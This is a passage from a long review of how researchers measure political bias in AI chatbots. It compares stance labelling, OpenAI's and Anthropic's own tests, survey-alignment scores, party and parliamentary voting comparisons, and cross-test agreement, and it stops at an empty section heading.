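There is also a reasonable case for short word limits. Equal lengths make answers easier to compare and label by hand. A short answer also shows which argument a model prioritizes, which matters to people who read only the first lines of a long reply. The limit didn't force models to take a side, since Gemini gave both sides within 30 words almost every time.

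A lack of space can explain why a model leaves out one side, but not why it nearly always leaves out the right. If GPT-5.5 had dropped arguments at random, its 25 one-sided answers would have split roughly evenly, but 24 of them were left-leaning. The space limit therefore seems to have made GPT-5.5 look more one-sided than it is, but not to have caused its leftward lean. The lean could still come partly from the questions. One was "Should the government decide what classes colleges teach or should academic freedom prevail?" Many conservatives would choose academic freedom too, but an answer in its favour could count as left-leaning.

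### Questions that few partisans disagree about

The replicator's last change was to keep only questions where at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-coded answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-coded one. This excluded the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would also answer no, so that answer from a model doesn't favour the Democrats' side.

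Dropping questions had a larger effect than the replicator's final percentages suggest. Those percentages are consistent with five answers to each of the 19 remaining questions, and the percentages for the full set with five answers to each of 30. If those counts are right, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers without a system prompt, and 36 of them were to the 11 dropped questions. Its answers were left-only 65 percent of the time on the dropped questions and 16 percent of the time on the rest. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to dropped questions.

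This is a good reason to distrust the Post's coding of those 11 questions, but not necessarily to discard them. Governments sometimes pursue policies that few voters support, and users will ask about them. The rule would also remove a question whose left-coded answer was unpopular even among Democrats, although endorsing that answer would be strong evidence of a left-wing lean. The replicator set the 30 percent threshold after the Post had published its results, and a different threshold would have kept different questions. Reporting the two groups separately would let readers see the pattern without accepting the rule.

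The rescored answers don't show that GPT-5.5 is free of a political lean. The replicator had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judge whether answers that mentioned both sides still favored one. On the retained questions, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, even though 81.1 percent included arguments from both sides. Most of the answers that would count as balanced under the Post's method must therefore have leaned left. For Claude, the figure was 29.5 percent, and all those answers included serious consideration of right-leaning views.

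A second scoring rated the overall position of each answer, including how it weighed the evidence and what it recommended. It rated 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers as left of centre, but only 10.5 percent as solidly left. It rated 81.1 percent of Claude's answers as even-handed and 15.8 percent as centre-left.

These judges came from the same two companies as the models they judged. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with about 94 percent of Fable 5's initial labels, but Fable 5 agreed with only about 85 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of those disagreements concerned answers written without the word limit, where Fable 5 sometimes chose "both" for an answer that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. GPT-5.6 Sol also matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels. The replicator labelled 30 answers without seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, and all 30 matched. But these checks mostly concern whether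 an answer contains each side's arguments, which is easier to decide than whether it subtly favors one.

### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT

AI companies also test their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". For example, in a charged conservative prompt on immigration, the user describes the country as "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't securing the border.

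GPT-5 thinking graded the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason. The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

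The score measures how much bias a reply contains but not its political direction, so a model that flatters liberals and one that flatters conservatives could get the same score. OpenAI found more bias in its models' replies to strongly liberal prompts than to strongly conservative ones. That could reflect the models' politics, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative, a problem similar to unequal question difficulty in tests that count wrong answers. The Decoder notes that the gap appeared smaller in GPT-5.

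OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that about 1 percent of political replies were biased. OpenAI didn't publish the actual share of replies that are political.

OpenAI defined the faults, wrote the prompts and example answers, and used GPT-5, one of the tested models, as the grader. This doesn't make the results false, and OpenAI has data on real use that outsiders lack. But any fault that GPT-5 can't recognise will be missing from every model's scores, including its own.

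### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported a test that used pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' health-care policy and the other for one defending the Republicans'. The test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and included stories and jokes as well as essays and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read both replies and judged whether one was better or they were similarly helpful. A model's even-handedness score is the share of pairs judged similarly helpful.

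Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent and Grok 4 scored 96, slightly ahead of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. The conditions weren't equal, because Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which Anthropic had recently updated with instructions about political even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions and checked its grader more thoroughly than OpenAI did in its report. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of the pairs in a subsample. That is higher than the 85 percent agreement between people in a similar exercise, but most pairs were even-handed, so two graders who usually chose "similar" would often agree by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* acknowledges this and gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, which implies that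 about 82 percent agreement would have occurred by chance.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which the model did the task in one reply and only said in the other that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Claude's grading suits the purpose of the test better, because a user who asks for an argument and gets a remark about complexity has received less help. Because the graders disagreed, part of Llama 4's low score depends on which model grades it.

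Anthropic has continued to report the measure. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives scores from April 2026 of 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95 percent for Opus 4.7. Scores this high leave little room to detect further improvement. A separate measure, of how often a model acknowledges opposing views, leaves more room. Anthropic originally found that Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in May with Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the new model acknowledges opposing views substantially more often than Opus 4.7.

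### Equal help for both sides

Anthropic's test measures unequal treatment, which is different from stance. A speechwriter who always votes Democratic may still write equally good speeches for both parties. The Post's question about the death penalty is like asking for the speechwriter's own opinion, while Anthropic's paired prompts are like comparing the speeches. A high even-handedness score for Claude is therefore compatible with the left-only answers in the Post's test. Conversely, a chatbot might give balanced answers to every policy question but write a detailed essay for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

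The two constructs can still be related. In IssueBench, the more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely positive texts about a neutrally worded issue, the less often it wrote purely negative ones when asked to (a correlation of −0.65). A default stance may therefore make a model less helpful to users who want it to argue the opposite. Some of this is desirable, since the issues included racism and domestic violence, which few people want a chatbot to defend as well as it criticizes them.

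The two requests in a pair must also deserve equally good answers. Some of Anthropic's prompts are requests for research that supports a position. If twenty good studies support one position and two support the other, a model that describes the evidence accurately will give a stronger reply for the first. The grader may then mark the pair as uneven, even though the model could make the replies equally persuasive only by exaggerating the weaker evidence or omitting some of the stronger. A tester could avoid this by using such prompts only where the evidence on both sides is comparable, and requesting arguments about values elsewhere.

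### Slanted truths and partisan facts

The main advantage of stance labels over error counts is that they can detect slant in a reply with no false statements. In the Dartmouth and Stanford study, one of Alibaba's models argued for abolishing the death penalty because "human life is always valuable". The reply didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and raters saw it as left-leaning. Harrison describes these omissions, which would not affect an error count.

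ChatGPT fit the same pattern in Forum AI's audit, making few errors but failing neutrality mostly in one direction. Omission and emphasis may also affect users more than outright errors do, because a user can look up a suspicious statistic but can't check an argument the model left out.

A weakness of stance labels is that they can treat accurate statements as partisan. The Post's replicator gives the example of tariffs. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do economic harm, and most Republicans cited it before Trump. A chatbot that reports this evidence today may be labeled left-leaning for an answer that would once have sounded Republican. Röttger and colleagues cite research by Suyash Fulay and others, who found that training models to be truthful tended to give them a left-leaning bias. Stance labels alone can't show whether such a model has become biased or has learned facts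 that currently suit one party.

Requiring both sides in every answer creates the opposite problem. Gemini scored as almost perfectly balanced in the Post's test partly because it offered an argument for conquering foreign territory. The Decoder objects that some right-coded positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so demanding a conservative answer would mean treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. OpenAI's rule is meant to avoid this by penalising one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. But someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and people with different politics often disagree about that.

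A tester can separate some of these cases by labelling each reply for both accuracy and stance. For a reply labelled left-leaning, Republican and Democratic raters could check each factual claim and then name the strongest relevant argument the reply left out. If the claims are accurate and the raters can't name a serious omission, the label probably reflects the current politics of the subject. If raters from both parties independently name the same missing argument, the reply is slanted even when all its factual claims are accurate.

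## Comparing answers with public opinion and party votes

Questionnaires and stance labels both require someone to decide which positions are left-wing. Testers can avoid that decision by asking a model questions that thousands of people have already answered. They then check whether its answers are more like those of respondents who called themselves Democrats or those who called themselves Republicans.

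### How the alignment score works

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues developed the best-known version of this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They gave models 1,498 multiple-choice questions with lettered options, taken from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects from guns to privacy.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Santurkar and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer option's letter and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100 percent. They compared the resulting distribution with the answers of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups, including Democrats and Republicans. They left out the option of refusing to answer and analysed refusals separately.

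To compare two sets of percentages, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement needed to turn one set into the other. Moving 10 percent of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by three options adds 0.3. The order of the options therefore matters. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for each question is

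alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) ÷ (N − 1)

The final score is the average over all the questions, and 1 means a perfect match.

Suppose a poll asks how big a problem gun violence is. The table gives invented answers for two parties and three models.

| | Very big | Moderately big | Small | Not a problem | Alignment with Democrats | Alignment with Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
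| Democrats | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Model that always says "very big" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Model that always says "moderately big" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Model that answers at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

To match the model whose answer is always "very big", 30 percent of the Democrats' answers would have to move one option, 20 percent two options and 10 percent three. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the alignment is 1 − 1.0 ÷ 3 = 0.67. For Republicans, the distance is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0, and the alignment is 0.33.

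This model is closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but it is as far from Democrats as the two parties are from each other. It always gives the Democrats' most common answer, which 60 percent of them didn't choose. No fixed answer scores above 0.73 with Democrats, because one answer can't represent a divided group. The model that answers at random, whose answers don't reflect a view on gun violence, scores higher with both parties.

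### The first results

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long out of date. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. For most models, the gap with the public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

Ada, a small base model, was closest to moderates (0.822). Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, was closest to liberals (0.721) and furthest from people who called themselves very conservative (0.661). Ada was still closer to liberals (0.798) than text-davinci-003 was, although many later papers cite text-davinci-003's result as evidence that such training moves models to the left.

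The main reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden about 99 percent of the time, a rate no large group of Democrats would reach. When the researchers compared it with each group's most common answers instead of the full spread of answers, it matched liberals and moderates well. Its answers on religion aligned with those of conservatives, so even its position relative to the groups depended on the subject.

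A model that gives the same answer every time may still be able to estimate how people's answers differ. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, asked GPT-4o-mini 84 questions from a large American survey in two ways. In one, it answered 20 times as a member of a group, such as conservative white women. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The estimates were closer than the individual answers to the real percentages in 77.3 percent of cases. The individual answers varied far too little, while the estimates varied slightly too much. A low alignment score is therefore poor evidence that a model can't estimate public opinion accurately.

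GPT-4.1, a newer model, shows a similar partisan gap. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) gave it Santurkar's questions in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* and found an alignment of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. The six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested were also closer to Democrats on most of Pew's questions.

### The pull of the letter A

Some of the early results may have had little to do with opinions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which asks about topics such as sex, health insurance and income. The labels on the options influenced all the models, and small ones especially tended to pick whichever answer was labelled "A". Reversing the options on the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem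 to represent a mostly female population.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the answer choices. The base models split their answers almost evenly among the choices, regardless of the question. Models with further training varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

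A model that divides its answers evenly will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew polls too. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. These groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories of ideology, income and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, had the least evenly spread answers in their categories. The score therefore partly measured how much each group disagreed internally.

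Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, and their results held. That check rules out a simple preference for one position in the list, but not an even split across the options, which would stay even in any order.

Answer order still affects newer models, though less than older ones. Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each of 159 questions. It chose the left-wing answer 78 percent of the time when that answer came first and 61 percent when it came second, an average of 70 percent. Reversing the order changed its usual choice on 18 percent of the questions. The content of the answers clearly influenced GPT-4.1 more than their order did, but a tester who used only one order would have misjudged the size of its lean.

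The probabilities of the answer letters can also misrepresent what a model would write. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of starting its reply with "A", a 1 percent chance of starting with "B", and a 97 percent chance of starting to explain why it has no opinion. After rescaling, it appears to favour A over B by two to one. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities often conflicted with written answers, especially on sensitive questions that models tend to refuse. Reading the written answer avoids this problem, but a tendency to agree with statements can still affect a multiple-choice reply. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) therefore tests models with both multiple-choice questions and open text.

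### ChatGPT's average American

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) took another approach in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*. They told GPT-4 to answer Pew's political typology quiz as an average American and compared its answers with Pew's 2021 survey. They collected 200 rounds of answers because the averages for some questions took about 100 rounds to settle.

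Motoki and colleagues used regression to measure how strongly the average American's answers to 19 questions, both real and as simulated by GPT-4, rose and fell with those of left-wing Americans. The slope was 0.752 for the simulated answers and 0.447 for the real ones. When the comparison was with right-wing Americans, both slopes were close to zero. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT's values are out of line with the average American's and biased to the left.

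The slopes are weaker evidence than they appear. A slope depends on how closely two sets of answers move together and on how much each set varies. The study's other figures imply a correlation with left-wing Americans' answers of 0.73 for GPT-4's version of the average American and 0.80 for the real public, so GPT-4's answers followed the left slightly less closely. Its slope was steeper because its answers varied about 1.8 times as much from question to question as the public's. GPT-4 may have attributed left-wing views to the average American, or it may have exaggerated the public's real views. Real people's average answers tend toward the middle of a scale because people disagree, but a model answering as one person doesn't average over different people's views.

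The task also measures GPT-4's beliefs about Americans, which can differ from the opinions it would give as its own. If its answer has the average American wanting a bigger government than surveys show, that is something like a factual error with a political direction.

Motoki and colleagues also had GPT-4 write short essays from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. The general essays were more similar to the left-wing ones on 13 of 19 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy. The other two themes were ties. A single overall figure would not show this variation between themes.

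### Agreement with German parties

In countries with many parties, testers often use voting-advice questionnaires, which compare a voter's answers with those of the parties. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) used one of these, the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 election. On average, three models agreed 79.3 percent with the Greens, about 76 percent with both the SPD and the Left, 47.3 percent with the CDU, and 33 percent with the AfD.

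In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave the same election's 38 statements to several open models in German and English. An answer identical to a party's counted as full agreement, an opposite answer as none, and "neutral" against a "yes" or "no" as half. The researchers then gave each party imaginary parliamentary seats in proportion to its agreement with the model, and averaged the parties' positions on a scale from −1 for the Left to +1 for the AfD.

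All the models scored left of centre, and larger ones were further left on average. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) averaged 9 percent of the way from the centre to the left-hand end, those with 32 billion averaged 14 percent, and larger models averaged 22 percent. But small models that often answer haphazardly will land near the centre, as Gemma 3 1B did on the Political Compass, so size may make a lean easier to detect without causing it. Size also wasn't the only difference between the groups, because the 32-billion-parameter models came from different developers than the others and used a different training method.

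Exler and colleagues spaced the five parties equally in seating order, which oddly puts the Greens at zero, the centre of the scale. A model whose imaginary parliament consisted entirely of Greens would therefore count as perfectly neutral. The real parliament is well to the right of zero. Exler and colleagues put it at 37 percent, although their formula gives about 21 percent for the seats won in February 2025 (64 for the Left, 120 for the SPD, 85 for the Greens, 208 for the CDU/CSU and 152 for the AfD). By either figure, a model that matched the newly elected parliament would count as biased to the right.

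### Votes in parliament

Parliaments vote on thousands of proposals, far more than the few dozen statements that designers choose for a voting-advice questionnaire. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the introductory arguments, kept only the action each motion called for, and told models to vote "for" or "against", with abstention also allowed for Spain. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and six small open models on all three countries' motions, plus one Norwegian and one Spanish model.

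In all three countries, the models' votes agreed most with those of left-wing and green parties and least with those of right-wing parties. In the Netherlands, for example, agreement was high with the Socialist Party and lowest with two far-right parties, the PVV and Forum for Democracy. Rewording the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall pattern.

Chen and colleagues also placed the models on the scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economics and on social and cultural issues. They fitted a regression to predict a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the regression recovered between 81 and 97 percent of the variation in the ratings.

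On these 0-to-10 scales, the models look more moderate. In the Netherlands they scored about 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on culture, where the progressive parties score 1 or 2. So the same votes make the models look close to the left in one analysis and near the middle in the other. The successful test with parties doesn't show which impression is more accurate, because parties vote in disciplined blocs and a model may combine positions that no party holds.

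Parties also vote tactically. A governing party may oppose a motion it likes because of a coalition agreement, and an opposition party may support one to embarrass the government. Agreement with a party's votes is therefore an imperfect measure of agreement with its ideology. A model that tends to answer "for" will also seem close to whichever parties support the most motions.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found evidence of the reverse effect in Switzerland by asking models to vote in 48 real referenda and comparing their votes with the parties' recommendations. On a voting-advice questionnaire, the models had agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referenda, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 percentage points more often than with the Social Democrats. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more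 often than other parties do, so a model that tends to vote against change will agree with them less. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 referenda and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate, so its votes reflect caution more than a left or right position.

### Changing only the party's name

A model can disagree with most of a party's proposals and still judge each one on its merits. Chen and colleagues tested for prejudice against the party itself by giving models the same motion many times, attributing it to a different party each time. Their index is the percentage of motions a model supports when they are attributed to a given party, minus the percentage it supports when no party is named. If support fell from 60 to 45 percent when the motions were attributed to the PVV, the PVV's index would be −15.

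The clearest negative scores were for conservative and far-right parties. GPT-4o mini showed a strong bias against right-wing parties in all three countries. Positive scores were generally smaller and followed ideology less closely. Llama 2 7B supported motions more when they were attributed to almost any Spanish party, and Mistral 7B supported them less when they were attributed to nearly any Norwegian party. Because adding any party's name can change a model's answers, differences between parties are more informative than one party's score.

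This is much better evidence of unequal treatment than a low rate of agreement, because the proposal stays the same. The main objection is that a party's name can be relevant information. A vague motion to "review" asylum rules probably means something different coming from a far-right party than from a green one, and a human legislator would take that into account. A precisely worded motion, such as one that sets a tax rate, would leave less room for this explanation.

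Models' advice to voters also shows why distance and prejudice need separate tests. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash recommend parties to 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy preferences and priorities. Gemini suggested the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that picks the party closest to the voter on the issues the voter cares about most. It hardly ever suggested the Left. Three other models had agreed least with the AfD and strongly with the Left in the Wahl-O-Mat test, so a prediction of Gemini's advice based on their answers would have been wrong.

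### Which public, and when

Surveys go out of date. Motoki and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a survey from 2021, and Santurkar's polls date from 2017 to 2021. American support for reducing immigration rose sharply between 2020 and 2024 and then fell in 2025. A model whose answers on immigration stayed the same would have seemed to move away from the public and then back. If a new model's answers differ from an old survey, a tester can't tell whether the model differs from the public or was trained on more recent text.

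The choice of population matters at least as much. Santurkar and colleagues limit their conclusions to the United States, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies their measure to public opinion in Asia. Even within one country, adults as a whole, voters and chatbot users hold different views, and a tester could reasonably choose any of these groups.

A good match with the chosen population can also be superficial, because the score considers each question separately. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns against treating high scores as genuine alignment. For example, half of a population might support both gun control and abortion rights while the other half opposes both. A model that chose each answer independently at random would match the percentages perfectly, but half the time it would combine views that nobody in the population holds together.

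### What a neutral score would be

One possible definition of neutrality is that a model's answers match the distribution of answers among the public. In the gun-violence example, if the two parties are equally large and include everyone, the public divides evenly among the four options, so a model that picks an option at random would score perfectly. It would represent the public but be useless to anyone who wanted a consistent answer. A model could instead always give the median answer, but this would hide the disagreement, and its "neutral" position would move as public opinion shifted.

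Majority opinion has a similar problem. GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority in 47 of the 48 Swiss referenda Barmettler tested. In some of those votes, the winning side got as little as 50.4 percent, so siding with the majority meant disagreeing with almost half the voters. GPT-5.4 may also have memorized some of the results from its training text. For six models with known release dates, Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on votes held after release, but there were too few of those votes to rule out memorization.

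Requiring a model to be equally distant from each party avoids favouring the larger one, but very different models can meet this standard. In the gun-violence example, a model that alternates between "very big" and "not a problem" has an alignment of 0.77 with each party, and so does one that alternates between the two middle answers. In a country with several parties, the result also depends on which ones the tester includes. Adding a second far-left party would move the point of equal distance to the left even if voters' opinions stayed the same.

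The remaining option is to give no answer. This suits questions about values on which a chatbot should not take sides, but a refusal cannot be compared with survey answers. Refusals can also be inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of Barmettler's referendum questions in German when given only a short summary, and 13 percent when given the full official text. If refusal counts as neutral, then the additional information made Gemini less neutral, regardless of how it voted.

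### Recorded opinions and correct answers

Alignment is easier to check than an error count. Santurkar and colleagues could look up how many Democrats chose each option, as any critic can, whereas Just Facts had to decide which answers were true and which side each false answer would suit.

But the benchmark consists of people's survey answers, which may be false. For much of the past thirty years, most Americans told pollsters that crime was rising nationally, while it was mostly falling. A model that gave the right answer would have scored lower on alignment with the public than one that repeated the mistake. If one party's supporters were more often mistaken, the accurate model would also seem to lean toward the other party. Testers can reduce this problem by removing questions that have a factual answer, though many survey questions mix facts with values. For example, whether easy access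 to guns contributes to gun violence is partly a question about causes, but people's answers also reflect what they think of gun control.

Researchers can use the same political records to test a model's political knowledge or its political views. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses the Wahl-O-Mat to test whether models know the parties' positions, as Lachenmaier and colleagues did. Exler and colleagues used it to test whether models agreed with those positions. A model can disagree with the AfD about a policy and still describe the party's position accurately.

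## Whether the methods agree with one another and predict behaviour

If error counts, questionnaires and stance tests all measured the same lean, a chatbot that scored as left-wing on one would usually score as left-wing on the others, and its scores would help predict its behaviour outside the tests. The most direct comparison comes from mid-2026, when three organisations published tests of the same four chatbots within a few months of each other.

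### Four chatbots tested three ways

Just Facts and the Washington Post both tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. For Claude, Just Facts used Opus 4.7 and the Post used Opus 4.8. Forum AI mentions GPT-5.5 in its account of NewsBench but doesn't give the versions of the other models. The Post's results in the table come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, which lists both the left-only and the right-only answers.

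| Chatbot | Just Facts: error rate on left-targeted questions minus right-targeted | NewsBench: neutrality failures, left to right | Washington Post: left-only answers | Washington Post: right-only answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +19 points | 16 to 1 | 80% | 3% |
| Gemini | +15 points | 5 to 1 | 7% | 0% |
| Claude | +10 points | 13 to 1 | 43% | 0% |
| Grok | −11 points | 1 to 4 | 40% | 33% |

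ChatGPT is furthest left in all three tests, but only narrowly in NewsBench. About 94 percent of its neutrality failures there leaned left, compared with 93 percent of Claude's. On election questions alone, Claude's failures were more lopsided than ChatGPT's.

The tests place Gemini and Claude in opposite orders from left to right. Gemini is further left in the Just Facts results, but only because it missed three more left-targeted questions than Claude. The Post found a much wider gap in the other direction. Claude gave 13 left-only answers out of 30, and Gemini gave two.

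Grok is on the right in two tests and slightly on the left in the third. The Post's percentages work out to 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only, so changing two questions could have reversed the result. The Decoder notes that Grok took only the right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Elon Musk's public views, but leaned left on many other topics. Gemini also gave two more left-only answers than right-only. Subtracting one count from the other would make the two chatbots look equally neutral, although Gemini gave both sides 28 times and Grok only eight.

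Four chatbots are too few to establish whether the methods agree. There are 24 ways to rank four chatbots, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking one time in 24. The Just Facts and NewsBench rankings differ by one swapped pair, and unrelated tests would agree at least that well one time in six. Three unrelated tests would all put the same chatbot furthest left one time in 16. A researcher would need about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between two tests, and more if many of the models came from the same few companies.

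In a fourth test, Vetto, an AI evaluation company, measured neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with another model playing the user. Four models judged the replies against 11 criteria. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57 percent, GPT-5.5 34 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 percent. Gemini, the most balanced chatbot in the Post's test, was the least neutral in this one. Both results could be right, because Vetto designed its conversations to be adversarial, and a chatbot that offers both sides in a 30-word answer may still take a side after 20 messages from a persistent user. Vetto's pass rates don't show which side a chatbot took.

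### Averaging several measures

Rozado tried to overcome the weaknesses of individual methods by combining four: partisan vocabulary, the stance of policy recommendations, the tone of comments about public figures, and the average score on three political questionnaires. He put the four measures on a common scale, with the average model at zero on each, and averaged them. This makes the measures comparable but removes whatever information they had about where neutral is.

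Chatbots leaned left on all four measures. The results differed for base models, which scored near the centre on the questionnaires and slightly to the left on the other three measures. Rozado suspects that the base models' answers were too incoherent for the questionnaires to detect a mild lean.

In Rozado's combined ranking of 20 chatbot models, an early version of xAI's Grok was the second least biased, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash were the most biased. In the Dartmouth and Stanford study, published the same year, raters saw Google's models as closest to neutral and xAI's as the second most slanted. The studies tested different versions, so some of the difference may reflect real changes in the models. But Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of measures might produce a different ranking. An average of different measures is also hard to interpret, because a model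 with left-wing vocabulary and centrist recommendations can get the same score as one with centrist vocabulary and left-wing recommendations.

### Three questionnaires and 26 models

In a study first posted in January 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues compared questionnaires on a larger set of 26 models. They gave each model the Political Compass and two similar online tests, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each. SapplyValues has 46 items and separate scales for economics, authority and cultural progressivism, while 8Values has 70 items and four scales.

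On the Compass, 25 of the 26 models (96.2 percent, though the study's abstract gives 96.3) were in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was left-wing on economics and slightly authoritarian.

The scores also seemed reliable. When the team gave seven models ten wordings of the prompt, differences between models accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation on most scales, and wording for less than 2 percent. But these percentages depend on how far apart the models are. One of the seven, Grok 4.1 Fast, averaged +3.0 on the economic scale, while the others ranged from −2.5 to −6.3. With a gap that wide, even moderate effects of wording make up a small share of the variation. The result therefore may not contradict Röttger and colleagues, who found that similar changes moved a model's score by several points.

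All ten wordings also came after an instruction telling the model that it was answering a survey "for academic research". Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers can depend heavily on who seems to be asking. Sakhawat and colleagues never varied this, so their results don't show whether the answers would stay stable if the apparent asker changed.

The economic scales of the three questionnaires appeared to agree very closely, with the Compass correlating at 0.92 with 8Values and 0.91 with SapplyValues. The p-values reported with these correlations fit about 70 data points, which suggests that the correlations were calculated from the seven models with ten wordings each. In a group this small, one outlier such as Grok 4.1 Fast can produce a high correlation. The average scores published for the 26 models give correlations of only 0.71 with 8Values and 0.53 with SapplyValues, and the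 latter falls to 0.37 without Grok 4. The questionnaires therefore all place nearly all these models left of centre on economics, but rank them much less consistently by how far left they are.

The social scale has a bigger problem. Across the 26 models, the Compass social score correlated at −0.64 with cultural progressivism on SapplyValues, but at only 0.05 with the SapplyValues authority scale. The first correlation is negative because libertarian scores on the Compass are below zero. The study also reports a correlation of 0.72 for progressivism with the scales aligned in the same direction. Reversing a scale changes only the sign of a correlation, so this figure probably comes from the seven-model group too.

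"Libertarian" is a misleading name for the models' Compass results. On the SapplyValues authority scale, 21 of the 26 models scored on the authoritarian side, most of them only slightly. Many of the Compass's social items are about sex, religion and raising children, and a model can give permissive answers to those while supporting a strong state.

Even the link between libertarian scores on the Compass and progressive scores on SapplyValues isn't dependable. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the base versions of two Llama 3 models with their instruction-tuned versions. On SapplyValues, the tuned versions were more progressive, by 2.2 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. On the Compass, they were less libertarian, by 3.3 and 1.6 points. A developer who relied on the Compass would have concluded that instruction tuning made the models more socially conservative.

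### Questionnaire scores and labelling errors

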